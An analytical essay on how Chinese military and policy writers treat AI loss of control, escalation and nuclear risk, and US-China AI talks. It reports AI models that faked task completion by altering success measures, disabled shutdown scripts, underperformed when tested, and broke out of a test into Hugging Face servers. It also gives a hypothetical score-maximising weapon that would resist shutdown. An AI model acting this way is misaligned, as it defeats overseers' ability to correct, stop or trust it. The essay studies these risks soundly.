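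In the 1980s the United States armed and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice. In 1986 the court held that the contras' violations of the law of war were not legally American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had *effective control* of the particular operations in which the violations took place. Financing, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations were not enough. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, such as mining Nicaragua's harbours.

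Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb whom the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal tried for crimes against civilians and prisoners. Some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia. In 1999 the tribunal's appeals chamber decided that effective control was too strict a test for an organised army. It was enough for a state to have *overall control*, meaning that it financed, trained, equipped or supported the group and also helped to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The state didn't have to order each operation. (In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use this looser test for state responsibility, though it allowed that the test might suit the question of whether a war is international.)

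Li's brief summary of the tests makes effective control stricter than the court did, because it requires proof of direct orders for the conduct in question. A state could control an operation without ordering a particular killing in it. Li suggests that both tests could apply by analogy if "the AI system" were substituted for the armed group.

Suppose an AI system manages a city's air defence. It combines the radar pictures, ranks incoming objects by threat, and assigns a missile to each. The crew can approve every shot or let the system fire automatically.

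| Situation | Out of control, by Li's definition? | Overall control? | Effective control, as Li states it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew orders each shot, and the system hits only enemy missiles | No | Yes | Yes |
| The system fires automatically and hits only enemy missiles, and the crew could stop it | No | Yes | No |
| The same, but the off switch has failed | Yes | Yes | No |
| The software labels an airliner a bomber, and the crew orders the shot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

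The state has overall control in every row, because its air force bought the system, trained it, placed the launchers and wrote the battle plan. This holds even when the system is shooting at airliners and not responding to the off switch. The state lacks effective control when the automatic system works perfectly under a watchful crew, but has it when the crew shoots down an airliner on bad advice. If the decision to switch to automatic fire counted as an order for every shot that followed, the state would have effective control in every row too.

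The analogy fails because the judges used the tests to decide whose acts the killings were, not whether anyone could have stopped them. They needed a test because the contras and the Bosnian Serb army had their own commanders, who might have been acting on their own behalf. A state's own soldiers operate its air-defence system, so the state is responsible for what they do with it whether or not the test is met. Applying the effective control test could even do harm, since a government could argue that the shot at the airliner was not its act because nobody had ordered it. Li presumably doesn't want that, since Li and Xie argued that nobody may use a machine's error as an excuse.

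The comparison does show the difference between directing a campaign and controlling each act in it. Li's entry also ends with a diagram that relates the level of control to risk, on a scale from absolute control to loss of control. Treating control as a matter of degree seems right, but to measure it, an engineer would want to know how many seconds the crew has to cancel a shot, how often the command gets through jamming, and whether the crew's screens show enough for them to realise they should cancel.

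### Self-awareness and misalignment

Li uses a scenario from Framework 2.0 as the model for a definition. It appears under a heading about AI "awakening" to self-awareness and escaping human control. According to the scenario, nobody can rule out that AI will one day make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It might then acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humanity for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces most of this to the first version of the framework in 2024. The 2025 version added the leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) cites Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who explained the principle as a guard against runaway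 risks that could threaten human survival.

AI researchers more often worry about misalignment, which means that a system pursues something other than what its designers or users wanted. This requires neither self-awareness nor a leap in intelligence. Suppose engineers train the air-defence system in a simulator that awards a point for every missile it shoots down, but forget to deduct points for airliners. The system will learn to fire at anything that might be a missile. It is misaligned from its first day, even though the crew can switch it off. A crew can also lose control of a well-aligned system if the off switch breaks. The two problems are most dangerous together, and misalignment can lead to loss of control. A sufficiently capable system might resist being switched off because it can't score points while it is off.

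Framework 2.0 doesn't explain why a machine would want power. The Chinese text of the scenario lists self-awareness and the search for power one after the other. The English version in Li's entry makes the link causal, saying that the earlier developments, including self-awareness, "could drive AI to seek external power". Someone who believed that would look for signs of consciousness, although a badly designed scoring rule is a more likely cause of power-seeking.

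Ma Xingjun, an AI safety researcher at Fudan University, told Zhang Jing for *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (2026) ("When AI starts upgrading itself, how do humans keep hold of the steering wheel?") that models in Ma's research sometimes reported finishing a task when they had actually changed the measure of success. Ma thinks talk of an AI doomsday is exaggerated, but worries that powerful agents could get out of control and do damage through cyberattacks.

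Framework 2.0 mentions aligning AI with human values, and it recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A stop button is a good remedy for a malfunction, but it is less reassuring against a machine that competes with people for control, because such a machine would presumably disable the button early on.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a hacking test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame for AI possibly losing control?"), a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, relays American comparisons with *The Terminator* but explains the incident using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. The example describes misalignment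 quite accurately for a general audience. The machine has no malice, but it covers the planet in paperclips because everything else is either raw material or in the way.

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published the next version of the framework in September. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to carry on with a task, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment to improve their scores. It classes these behaviors as defects in the models, whereas version 2.0 listed the prospect of a self-aware machine among AI's wider effects on society. Version 3.0 still lists escape from human control among those wider effects, but its account of how a model goes wrong is now close to what AI researchers mean by misalignment. It also uses 失控 (loss of control) for a much more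 mundane problem, in which one robot in a warehouse or an unmanned swarm malfunctions and sets off failures in the others.

### Machines that enslave humanity

The best-known Chinese military text on machines escaping human control is a 2019 article by Cai and three colleagues at the Academy of Military Science. They warned of a superintelligence that could evolve by itself and might lead to "machines controlling society or even enslaving humanity" (Metcalf's translation). This was one of five ethical issues they listed. The others included how to set rules for unmanned vehicles when an algorithm makes the choices, and the danger of one-sided wars between people and machines.

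The article was four pages long and also covered technical and strategic risks, so little of it can have been about enslavement. Metcalf reports no explanation of how the machines would take over, which makes the warning read rather like science fiction. But a year earlier, China had included the ability to evolve beyond expectations among the traits of the weapons it proposed to ban.

In 2023, *PLA Daily* retold a story about a drone that killed its operator to get a higher score. This example is better on this point because it includes a mechanism. The American officer who told the story later said it was a thought experiment and had never happened, but it still illustrates misalignment well because the drone pursued only its score.

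Rong and Hu (2025) gave the subject much more thought in their *PLA Daily* article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches human ability in all areas. Both authors worked at the PLA National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, a former major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They ask whether people could control a powerful AGI, but don't answer.

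They are also undecided about letting AGI fire weapons. They argue that AGI loses much of its power to deter if people keep the right to fire, but that machines will decide who lives and dies if people give AGI that right. They nevertheless conclude that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values.

Rong and Hu give two weak reasons for keeping people in charge: people might misuse AI in a moment of passion or impulse, and AI can never be free of bias because humans train it. Both are reasons to distrust people, so they don't support putting people in charge, unless Rong and Hu mean that calmer people should supervise the impulsive ones. Neither reason resolves Hinton's concern, because insisting that people must control AI won't help if they can't control something more intelligent than themselves.

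The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as buying AI and connecting it to command systems. The RAND study likewise found little attention to uncontrolled AI in the Chinese journals it reviewed. Among civilians, He and colleagues list disasters caused by loss of control among the ethical problems, and want preventing a major human catastrophe to be the bottom line for military AI.

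On this evidence, 失控 in PLA writing is mostly an engineering worry about unreliable software and broken links. The idea of machines rebelling appears occasionally, in a list of risks, a borrowed anecdote or an open question. It often comes from Western sources, including films and scientists like Hinton. In March 2026 the defence ministry called for preventing 失控, and in July Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. These are policy statements about who should be in charge, and they don't depend on any theory of how machines might rebel.

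Since the OpenAI incident, it has become harder to separate film imagery from engineering. Zhong quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. That is a fair objection to the self-aware machine of Framework 2.0, but the models that broke into Hugging Face did so to pass a test, which required no human ambitions. A PLA engineer who trains a targeting system to maximise a score could run into the same problem, and could test for it without believing in conscious machines.

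## Accidental escalation and nuclear risk

If a machine fires without orders, the other side's response may do more harm than the shot itself. A conflict escalates when it grows more intense, as when a collision at sea leads to missile strikes. Escalation is deliberate when one side raises the violence on purpose, perhaps to frighten the other into backing down, and accidental when it results from acts whose effect nobody intended or foresaw.

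Accidental escalation may start with a malfunction, such as a patrol drone firing on a coastguard ship, or with an action that a commander ordered and the other side misread. For example, a navy might send twenty underwater drones to map the seabed, and a country whose nuclear-armed submarines use those waters might think the drones were hunting them.

### How AI could make a crisis worse

*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, mostly by authors at the PLA or in the defence industry. Nearly every article that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. The authors also feared that conventional wars would be more likely to turn nuclear. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology, for example, expected large-scale military use of AI to make the start and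 growth of crises more uncertain and harder to control.

These articles are probably much the same as the 59 in Bresnick's CSET study, so they can't show how common such worries are among Chinese specialists either. He doesn't say how many dealt with escalation, and he cautions that none is authoritative PLA guidance.

One danger is lack of time, because an army whose AI finds targets in seconds puts pressure on its enemy to respond just as fast. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023) translate a Chinese argument that leaders facing a nuclear threat are under more pressure to strike first because they have so little time to decide.

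Acting quickly is more dangerous when the information is wrong. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes a worry that scarce or biased data will lead AI systems to misjudge a situation, citing a 2022 article by Zhang Dongdong in the Shanghai journal *Global Review* and an American article. Because the systems are opaque, neither side can tell why the other's AI acted or what it will do next. A general who knows that an enemy captain is cautious may guess that a shot was a mistake, but he has no similar basis for judging software he has never seen.

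Someone could also cause the mistake deliberately. A July 2021 *PLA Daily* article, cited in Alex Lewis Richter's 2025 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, discusses how an enemy might fool an AI model by showing or hiding information according to how the model weighs it. An October 2021 article in *Information Security and Communications Privacy* warned that someone could fake recordings of political and military leaders and leak them to another country's intelligence service. The forger might be a third party hoping to start a war between two countries.

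Other Chinese writers share Hong's worry that uncrewed weapons make force easier to use. A government that sends a drone deliberately may still escalate a conflict by accident, if the other side shoots the drone down and the two governments disagree about how serious that is. But the absence of a crew can also make it easier for governments to stop. After Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone.

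### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

A country has a second-strike capability if it could suffer a nuclear attack and still retaliate. This capability deters attack, and it depends largely on hiding weapons on lorries and submarines so that no enemy can expect to destroy them all. China has more reason than the United States to worry about losing this capability, because its arsenal is smaller and it has six ballistic-missile submarines, compared with fourteen for the United States.

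Yuan traces the fear that AI will find these weapons to Luo Yi in *World Affairs* (2019) and to Wu Xiaolong, Shi Zhaozu and Xia Liangbing in *Cruise Missiles* (2020). Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao applied it to China and the United States in *Global Review* in 2025. American AI might locate Chinese launchers on land and at sea, precision weapons might destroy most of them, and better missile defences might then stop any missiles China fired back. Some of those precision weapons would be conventional, so the United States could disarm China without using a nuclear weapon. China would probably respond by making its nuclear forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences.

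The July 2021 *PLA Daily* article described drone swarms that could slip through air defences and attack nuclear launchers, command posts and warning radars. The result would be "unilaterally assured destruction", in which only one side can destroy the other.

Other Chinese authors think this is exaggerated. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies* pointed out that drones with ordinary explosives can't destroy reinforced silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. They would also struggle to find lorries in mountain caves or submarines in the ocean. Some of the texts that Su and Yuan translate likewise argue that AI won't fundamentally change whether the great powers' nuclear weapons can survive an attack or get through defences.

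The point about range looks weaker since June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled small drones close to Russian air bases and destroyed several nuclear-capable bombers. But those bombers were parked in the open, and the sceptics' arguments about silos and submarines still hold, so they have the better case on whether a disarming strike would work. The pessimists may have the better case on how leaders would behave. One of them argues that AI can cause instability by making retaliation less credible, even if the country could still retaliate. A leader who suspects that the enemy can find his launchers has a reason to use them early, even if he is wrong.

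Some of the nuclear dangers in this literature involve deliberate escalation, which safer software wouldn't prevent. One author predicts that a country losing an intelligentized war would be tempted to use tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative locally.

### AI in nuclear command and early warning

Chinese writers discuss several uses for AI in nuclear command that stop well short of letting it launch a missile. Authors in the *Journal of Intelligence* suggested in 2021 that AI could sort large amounts of data from warning sensors, separate false alarms from real ones, and draft possible responses. They expected this to give commanders more time.

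Others are more worried. Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, argued in April 2025 in *The Paper*, a Shanghai news outlet, that AI in nuclear command would increase the risk of misjudgement. According to a text that Su and Yuan translate, people would find it hard to stop a false alarm from an intelligent warning system. Yuan lists risks including errors nobody can explain and escalation based on corrupted data, drawing on Yang Zhirui in *Theory and Practice of Science and Technology* (2024) and Lu Chuanying in *People's Tribune* (2025). Yuan concludes that Chinese analysts have fairly little trust in AI for this purpose and want people to remain central.

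These surveys overlap, so they shouldn't count as independent measures of Chinese opinion. For example, Yuan and the Jamestown Foundation both rely on Zhang Gaosheng's article. The surveys also contain very little about China's own nuclear command systems, because China publishes almost nothing on the subject and its analysts write mostly about American and Russian systems.

### An illustration: the 99 percent warning system

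Suppose an AI classifier examines everything that a country's warning sensors pick up. It detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of harmless events, such as space launches and meteors. If *p* is the share of events that are real attacks, then

P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

Suppose also that the sensors pick up 1,000 harmless events a year and that a real attack comes once a century. (All of these numbers are invented.) Over the century, the classifier examines 100,000 harmless events and one attack. It raises about 1,000 false alarms and almost certainly detects the attack. Any given alarm therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of being real, even though the classifier is right 99 percent of the time.

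The officer's best protection is to wait for more evidence. If two other systems are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, the chances change quickly:

| Independent systems reporting an attack | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One | 0.1 percent |
| Two | 9 percent |
| Three | 91 percent |

A second system would dismiss 99 out of every 100 false alarms. But if each reading takes four minutes and the officer has only five minutes to decide, he must act on the first reading, when the alarm is almost certainly false. With twelve minutes, he could wait for all three readings. Shortening the decision window removes the checks that made the warning system safe, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

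Three readings are also much weaker evidence if the same AI model processes all of them, because it may make the same mistake three times. This is one reason to share Yuan's worry that AI could become a single point of failure in nuclear command.

A crisis also changes how leaders interpret an alarm. If they are so afraid of war that they think one event in a hundred is an attack, a single alarm will seem as likely to be real as false. They may be right, since attacks are more likely in a crisis. But if their fear comes from a faked video or a misread exercise, they will find a false alarm more convincing even though an attack is no more likely.

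AI could make alarms more reliable, as the *Journal of Intelligence* paper suggested. If a better classifier raised a false alarm for only one harmless event in 10,000, the chance that a single alarm was real would rise from 0.1 percent to 9 percent, the same as waiting for a second system to confirm the alarm. To show statistically that the classifier was that good, engineers would need about 30,000 harmless events without a false alarm, which would take 30 years at this rate. It would be even harder to show that it detects 99 percent of real attacks, because there have been none to test it on.

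The danger of a false alarm depends on how a country plans to respond. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If it waited for a nuclear explosion before retaliating, it couldn't retaliate against a false alarm. However, the US Defense Department judged in December 2024 that China was building sensors that would allow it to launch on warning, before the first warhead exploded. If China launched on a false alarm, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons, despite its no-first-use policy.

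False alarms are therefore more dangerous when leaders believe that AI has exposed their hidden launchers. They will want to fire on warning, whereas they could wait out the alarm if they expected the launchers to survive an attack.

### The older confidence about crises

Chinese military theory has traditionally been more relaxed about crises. According to Bresnick, it holds that Beijing can control a military crisis and use it to gain an advantage. PLA guidance from 2013 treated measured escalation as a useful way to achieve political aims. Strategists were fairly optimistic that planning and technology would let China steer the course of a local conventional war, but they were less confident about a nuclear war.

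China has sometimes behaved as if it considered the other side's anxiety more useful than a quick end to a crisis. It cut military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and it didn't answer the American defence secretary's calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

Bresnick suggests that AI may be changing Chinese strategists' minds. The argument is plausible because controlling a crisis takes time, reliable information and a fair idea of what the other side will do, and AI could reduce all three. It also matters that most of the authors worked for the PLA or its suppliers, so they had no professional reason to criticize a technology that their employers were eager to buy.

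There is little evidence, however, that anyone has changed their mind. Bresnick compares two bodies of writing, and doesn't identify an author who once believed crises could be controlled and then lost that confidence because of AI. The pessimists may never have shared the older view. Official thinking about controlling wars had already become more cautious over several years, so AI needn't be the cause. Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises.

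Some of the pessimism also comes from Western scholarship. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose account of AI in nuclear systems follows a 2019 article by James Johnson, a Western scholar. Their account is therefore weak evidence of a change in Chinese doctrine, though the worry may still be sincere. Yuan still found in 2026 that the writers on nuclear weapons were generally confident that the great powers could keep the nuclear balance stable, because current uses of AI are limited and nuclear states protect their weapons by hardening, hiding and duplicating them.

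Even a real loss of confidence wouldn't necessarily make China more careful. A government that expects AI to make crises unpredictable might avoid them, or it might hope that fear will make the other side back down first.

### What Xi and Biden agreed

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The promise on human control was probably easy for China to make. A year earlier, Su and Yuan had found a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist with strategic command and that people should make the final decision.

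The promise rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but it doesn't cover nearly everything that comes before the decision to launch. AI could still sort the warnings, choose targets and write the list of options. The officer in the illustration, or the leader he advises, could start a nuclear war in response to a false alarm without breaking the promise, because a person would have made the decision.

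The United States, Britain and France have gone further in a joint statement that calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would presumably cover early warning. The wording still leaves room to argue about how much a person must do, such as whether glancing at a classifier's output counts as involvement.

Xi and Biden's promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons doesn't restrict conventional missiles, drones or cyberattacks that AI directs at nuclear launchers and command networks. These attacks are among the main dangers that Chinese authors describe. The promise also doesn't define human control or provide a way to check compliance. Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, noted in February 2026 that the two countries agreed on the principle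 even as both showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

### Talks since then

Unofficial experts have tried to fill some of these gaps. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) sets out proposals made in September 2026 by two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University (presumably the Jiang of the *Global Review* article). A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), summarises them.

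Sisson proposed that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might exceed its instructions, and its victim would struggle to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. Jiang proposed banning AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems and from deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries couldn't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. This may be the hardest of the proposals to carry out, because the two sides' glossaries define the phrase so differently.

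The ban on autonomous attacks would address a danger that the 2024 promise does not cover. Compliance would be difficult to verify, since a victim can seldom tell from an attack whether a person approved it. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Jiang also asked for a military hotline for AI incidents. He described a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A hotline would let one government tell the other that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

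The US and Chinese governments have moved in this direction. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) notes that they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a Beijing summit in May 2026. After Xi visited Washington in September, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI that would meet again in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

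The American announcement refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. A bigger problem is that neither announcement defines an incident, and the two sides' expert glossaries already disagree about what counts as loss of control.

The Chinese account of the September meeting adds that AI "must be kept under human control". This covers more than the 2024 promise, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer because it doesn't mention any particular decision. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the new arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. She thinks they are better understood as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to make rivals more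 transparent to each other) than as arms control.

The US-China talks may also have little to do with weapons. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the November talks were still due, and public statements hadn't explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

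The staffing matters because of how China has used hotlines before. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, wrote in January 2026 that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer. That might be soon enough to explain a drone that strayed into foreign airspace and crashed, but it would be too late for a missile alarm that leaves five minutes to decide. To respond that quickly, Beijing would have to let a duty officer send a message such as "this was not an attack" without waiting for Xi. It would also have to want to reassure the other side, and it might not want to if it still hoped to gain from the crisis.

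## The argument that American hegemony drives the danger

Many Chinese writers who worry about military AI blame the United States more than the technology. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The United States seeks absolute military superiority, and through it hegemony.
2. AI offers a way to get it.
3. Other countries, above all China, have to respond or become vulnerable.
4. The leader's conduct is therefore the source of the danger, and the way to reduce the danger is to restrain the leader.

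Ding and Jiang (2025) argue in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* that American military AI makes a nuclear first strike more tempting, a crisis harder to contain and an arms race more likely. They want China to gain more say over international rules so that it can restrain (制约) American attempts to use AI for absolute superiority and hegemony.

These texts seldom define hegemony (霸权), but they use it to mean that a country is strong enough to impose its will on others and does so. A country could be that strong without imposing its will. In a March 2026 statement, Jiang Bin objected to using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military hegemony" (绝对军事霸权), not to having the lead. The ministry's English version uses the milder phrase "absolute military dominance", which could describe a lead alone.

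Ding and Jiang take their account of arms races from the Chinese arms-control scholar Li Bin. In this account, arms-race stability is low if one side's build-up readily leads its rival to build up too, regardless of which side is stronger or which one started.

### Jiang Bin and *The Terminator*

According to the ministry's bilingual text, Jiang Bin made the statement in response to a question that mentioned an American demand that technology companies let the military use their AI without restriction, and the extensive use of AI against Venezuela and Iran.

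The demand had led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its model Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February the US government told its agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon blacklisted the company and confirmed that Elon Musk's Grok was cleared for classified use, according to AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), citing US Central Command, reported that American forces used AI tools to manage data during a campaign in Iran that hit 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

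Jiang Bin condemned militarising AI without limits, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, giving it too much influence over decisions about war, and letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. He said these practices could lead to loss of control and could even make the disasters of the American film *The Terminator* come true. In the film, a computer that runs American defences starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity.

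The film supports only part of his case. Its disaster happens because people gave a machine control of their weapons, and it could have happened just as easily to a country that wanted only to defend itself. Any army could make three of the four mistakes on Jiang Bin's list, while the other, violating sovereignty, requires an aggressor. His statement combines a warning about machines with an accusation against the United States, and a reader could accept either without the other.

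News organisations emphasised different parts of it. *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, put hegemony in its headline. Xinhua's English report left out the film, while AFP led with it.

On 24 September a reporter again asked Jiang Bin about the American military's wide use of AI. In Sina's short report of his answer, he said that people must lead military AI, and that weapon systems must always stay under human control (this time in Chinese) and operate within international rules. The report contains no mention of hegemony or *The Terminator*. He spoke within days of Xi's visit to Washington. On 26 September the foreign ministry was also conciliatory, saying that it respected the American preference for the term "super intelligence".

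The Pentagon hadn't become more cautious in the meantime. In May it had announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, according to *Drawing the Line* (2026), an article from a Fudan University centre. Diplomacy is therefore a more likely reason for the softer answer than a change in the danger.

### American ambitions and what AI can deliver

There is good evidence that the United States wants to stay ahead. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly. The American military budget for 2025 was about $850 billion, roughly three and a half times China's official budget, according to figures in The Star's *The AI race* (2026). Chinese critics also see a change of attitude. In *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The new stage of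 US-China AI competition in the Trump 2.0 period"), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025) list "de-ethicisation" (去伦理化) among the features of current American AI policy.

"Unrestricted" is an exaggeration. The Pentagon described its May agreements as covering "lawful operational use", so the law still set limits. The Pentagon had refused to accept Anthropic's own limits beyond those set by law.

The claim that AI can deliver absolute superiority is weaker. Some of Ding and Jiang's examples are sound, such as Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse drone video automatically. Others hardly involve AI, such as better data storage in a system that sends orders to nuclear forces, and new warhead components that time the explosion more precisely. They also say that nobody can rule out a nuclear strike by a B-21 bomber with no crew, because the aircraft is meant to have an uncrewed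 version. This suggests that such a strike might be technically possible, but it isn't evidence that the United States plans one.

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, which reviewed 58 articles from 2016 to 2020, found that Chinese experts tended to credit the American military with more AI than public reporting supported. The study compares this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in missiles.

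Not every Chinese study of American military AI exaggerates. In 2024, Yang Xiao and colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology examined American strategy, spending and research, and concluded that the United States still had a relative advantage in the best and most original work. Yuan cites Yang Nan's 2025 article in *Contemporary International Relations*, on the American AI arms posture and its strategic effects, as an example of how closely Chinese analysts follow AI in other countries' nuclear forces. Such close attention does not imply a belief that AI will make the United States supreme.

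Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) reject the idea outright. They argue that AI strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence without upsetting the stability that rests on nuclear weapons, and so helps preserve a fragile balance. If they are right, the United States can't use AI to escape nuclear retaliation, and its superiority will never be absolute.

### Who is responding to whom?

Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) expect American strategy to prompt other countries to change theirs. Ding and Jiang go further and say that China will be "forced" (被迫) to make up for its weaknesses.

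American officials explain their own hurry in much the same way. Sam Bresnick told The Star that officials in the Trump administration look at what China is doing and conclude that they must get commercial technology into the military to stay competitive. An older Hoover Institution essay likewise found that each country's view of the other's progress had been a key influence on its AI efforts. Both countries are therefore responding to each other, and each can cite the other's latest step as the reason for its own.

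The examples Ding and Jiang give of the Chinese response don't show that American AI came first. They name the DF-41, an intercontinental missile, and cite a state television report from November 2017 that already praised its test record, only seven months after Project Maven began. American missile defences and conventional weapons are a more plausible reason for building the DF-41.

Even if a country has to respond to a rival's military AI, it does not have to respond in kind. If China fears that AI will find its mobile missile launchers, it could use more decoys or dig more tunnels without building drones that pick their own targets.

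Chinese writers also describe AI as an opportunity. Yuan reports a hope that AI will let the PLA "overtake on the curve" (弯道超车), as a driver passes a faster car on a bend. Ding and Jiang use the same phrase in urging the PLA to improve its theory of intelligentized warfare. The RAND study connects the PLA's AI programme with the aim of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. If the Americans slowed down, an army with that aim might speed up rather than simply feel relieved that the threat had eased.

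*PLA Daily* sometimes gives an explanation of the danger that doesn't depend on the United States. An October 2026 article on the trend towards intelligentization opens by citing Friedrich Engels's claim that technical advances, once armies use them, force a change in how they fight, often against the commander's will. In their January 2025 article, Rong and Hu expected cheap equipment to start a new arms race, and noted that small and medium-sized countries were already buying large numbers of drones. On either account, restraining the United States would slow the race but wouldn't stop it.

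Ding and Jiang themselves give another reason to doubt that restraining the United States would be enough. They point out that private companies now lead in AI and have a commercial interest in producing it cheaply and in quantity, so the technology will spread whatever any one government does. The Chinese government's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would also do little to restrain the United States, since it would cover almost no American weapons.

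### Is a follower's race defensive?

Defenders of China's build-up can reply that catching up is different from trying to dominate. A country has good reason to protect exposed nuclear forces, and doing so can make war less likely. This argument is persuasive for moving missile lorries more often, which makes them no more dangerous to the United States. The American military is also much richer, which supports the argument that China is catching up.

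The argument is less persuasive for much of what China is building. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, describes the underwater drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and autonomous jets at Beijing's parade in September 2025. A related CSET report, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), draws on thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Yuan quotes a study according to which China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space and eventually aims to track American submarines around the world. Some of those submarines are part of America's second-strike capability, so tracking them would pose the same kind of threat that Ding and Jiang accuse the United States of posing.

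Even a defensive motive might not reassure anyone. Ding and Jiang argue that outsiders can't easily tell whether military AI is meant for attack or defence, because the software is opaque and the same drone can scout or strike. Their point is about American weapons, but it applies equally to Chinese ones.

These writers also judge the same technology differently depending on which country uses it. When the United States puts AI into nuclear command, they warn that officers will trust it too much and that poor training data may cause a fatal misjudgement. When they recommend improving China's own warning and command systems as part of an AI build-up, they expect more time for decisions, better information and greater stability in a crisis. Both effects are possible, but Chinese officers could trust a machine too much as easily as American ones, and China has no more data on nuclear wars than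 the United States.

Wu Qiong (2025) finds that Russia has some defensive reasons for militarising AI, including threats on its borders and other powers' efforts to do the same. Wu nevertheless concludes that the Russian programme deepens the arms race with NATO, raises the risk of accidental war, makes war more tempting as a first resort and makes responsibility for it less clear. Other Chinese authors attribute largely the same dangers to American hegemony, but Wu attributes them to a country that is behind the United States in AI.

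### What the argument does at home

The Anthropic dispute gave Chinese authors another American example of problems that the PLA may share. In an interview reproduced in *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao said that current language models are too unpredictable and fragile for lethal autonomous weapons. Yuan reports that the PLA uses such models too, in robot dogs that run on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

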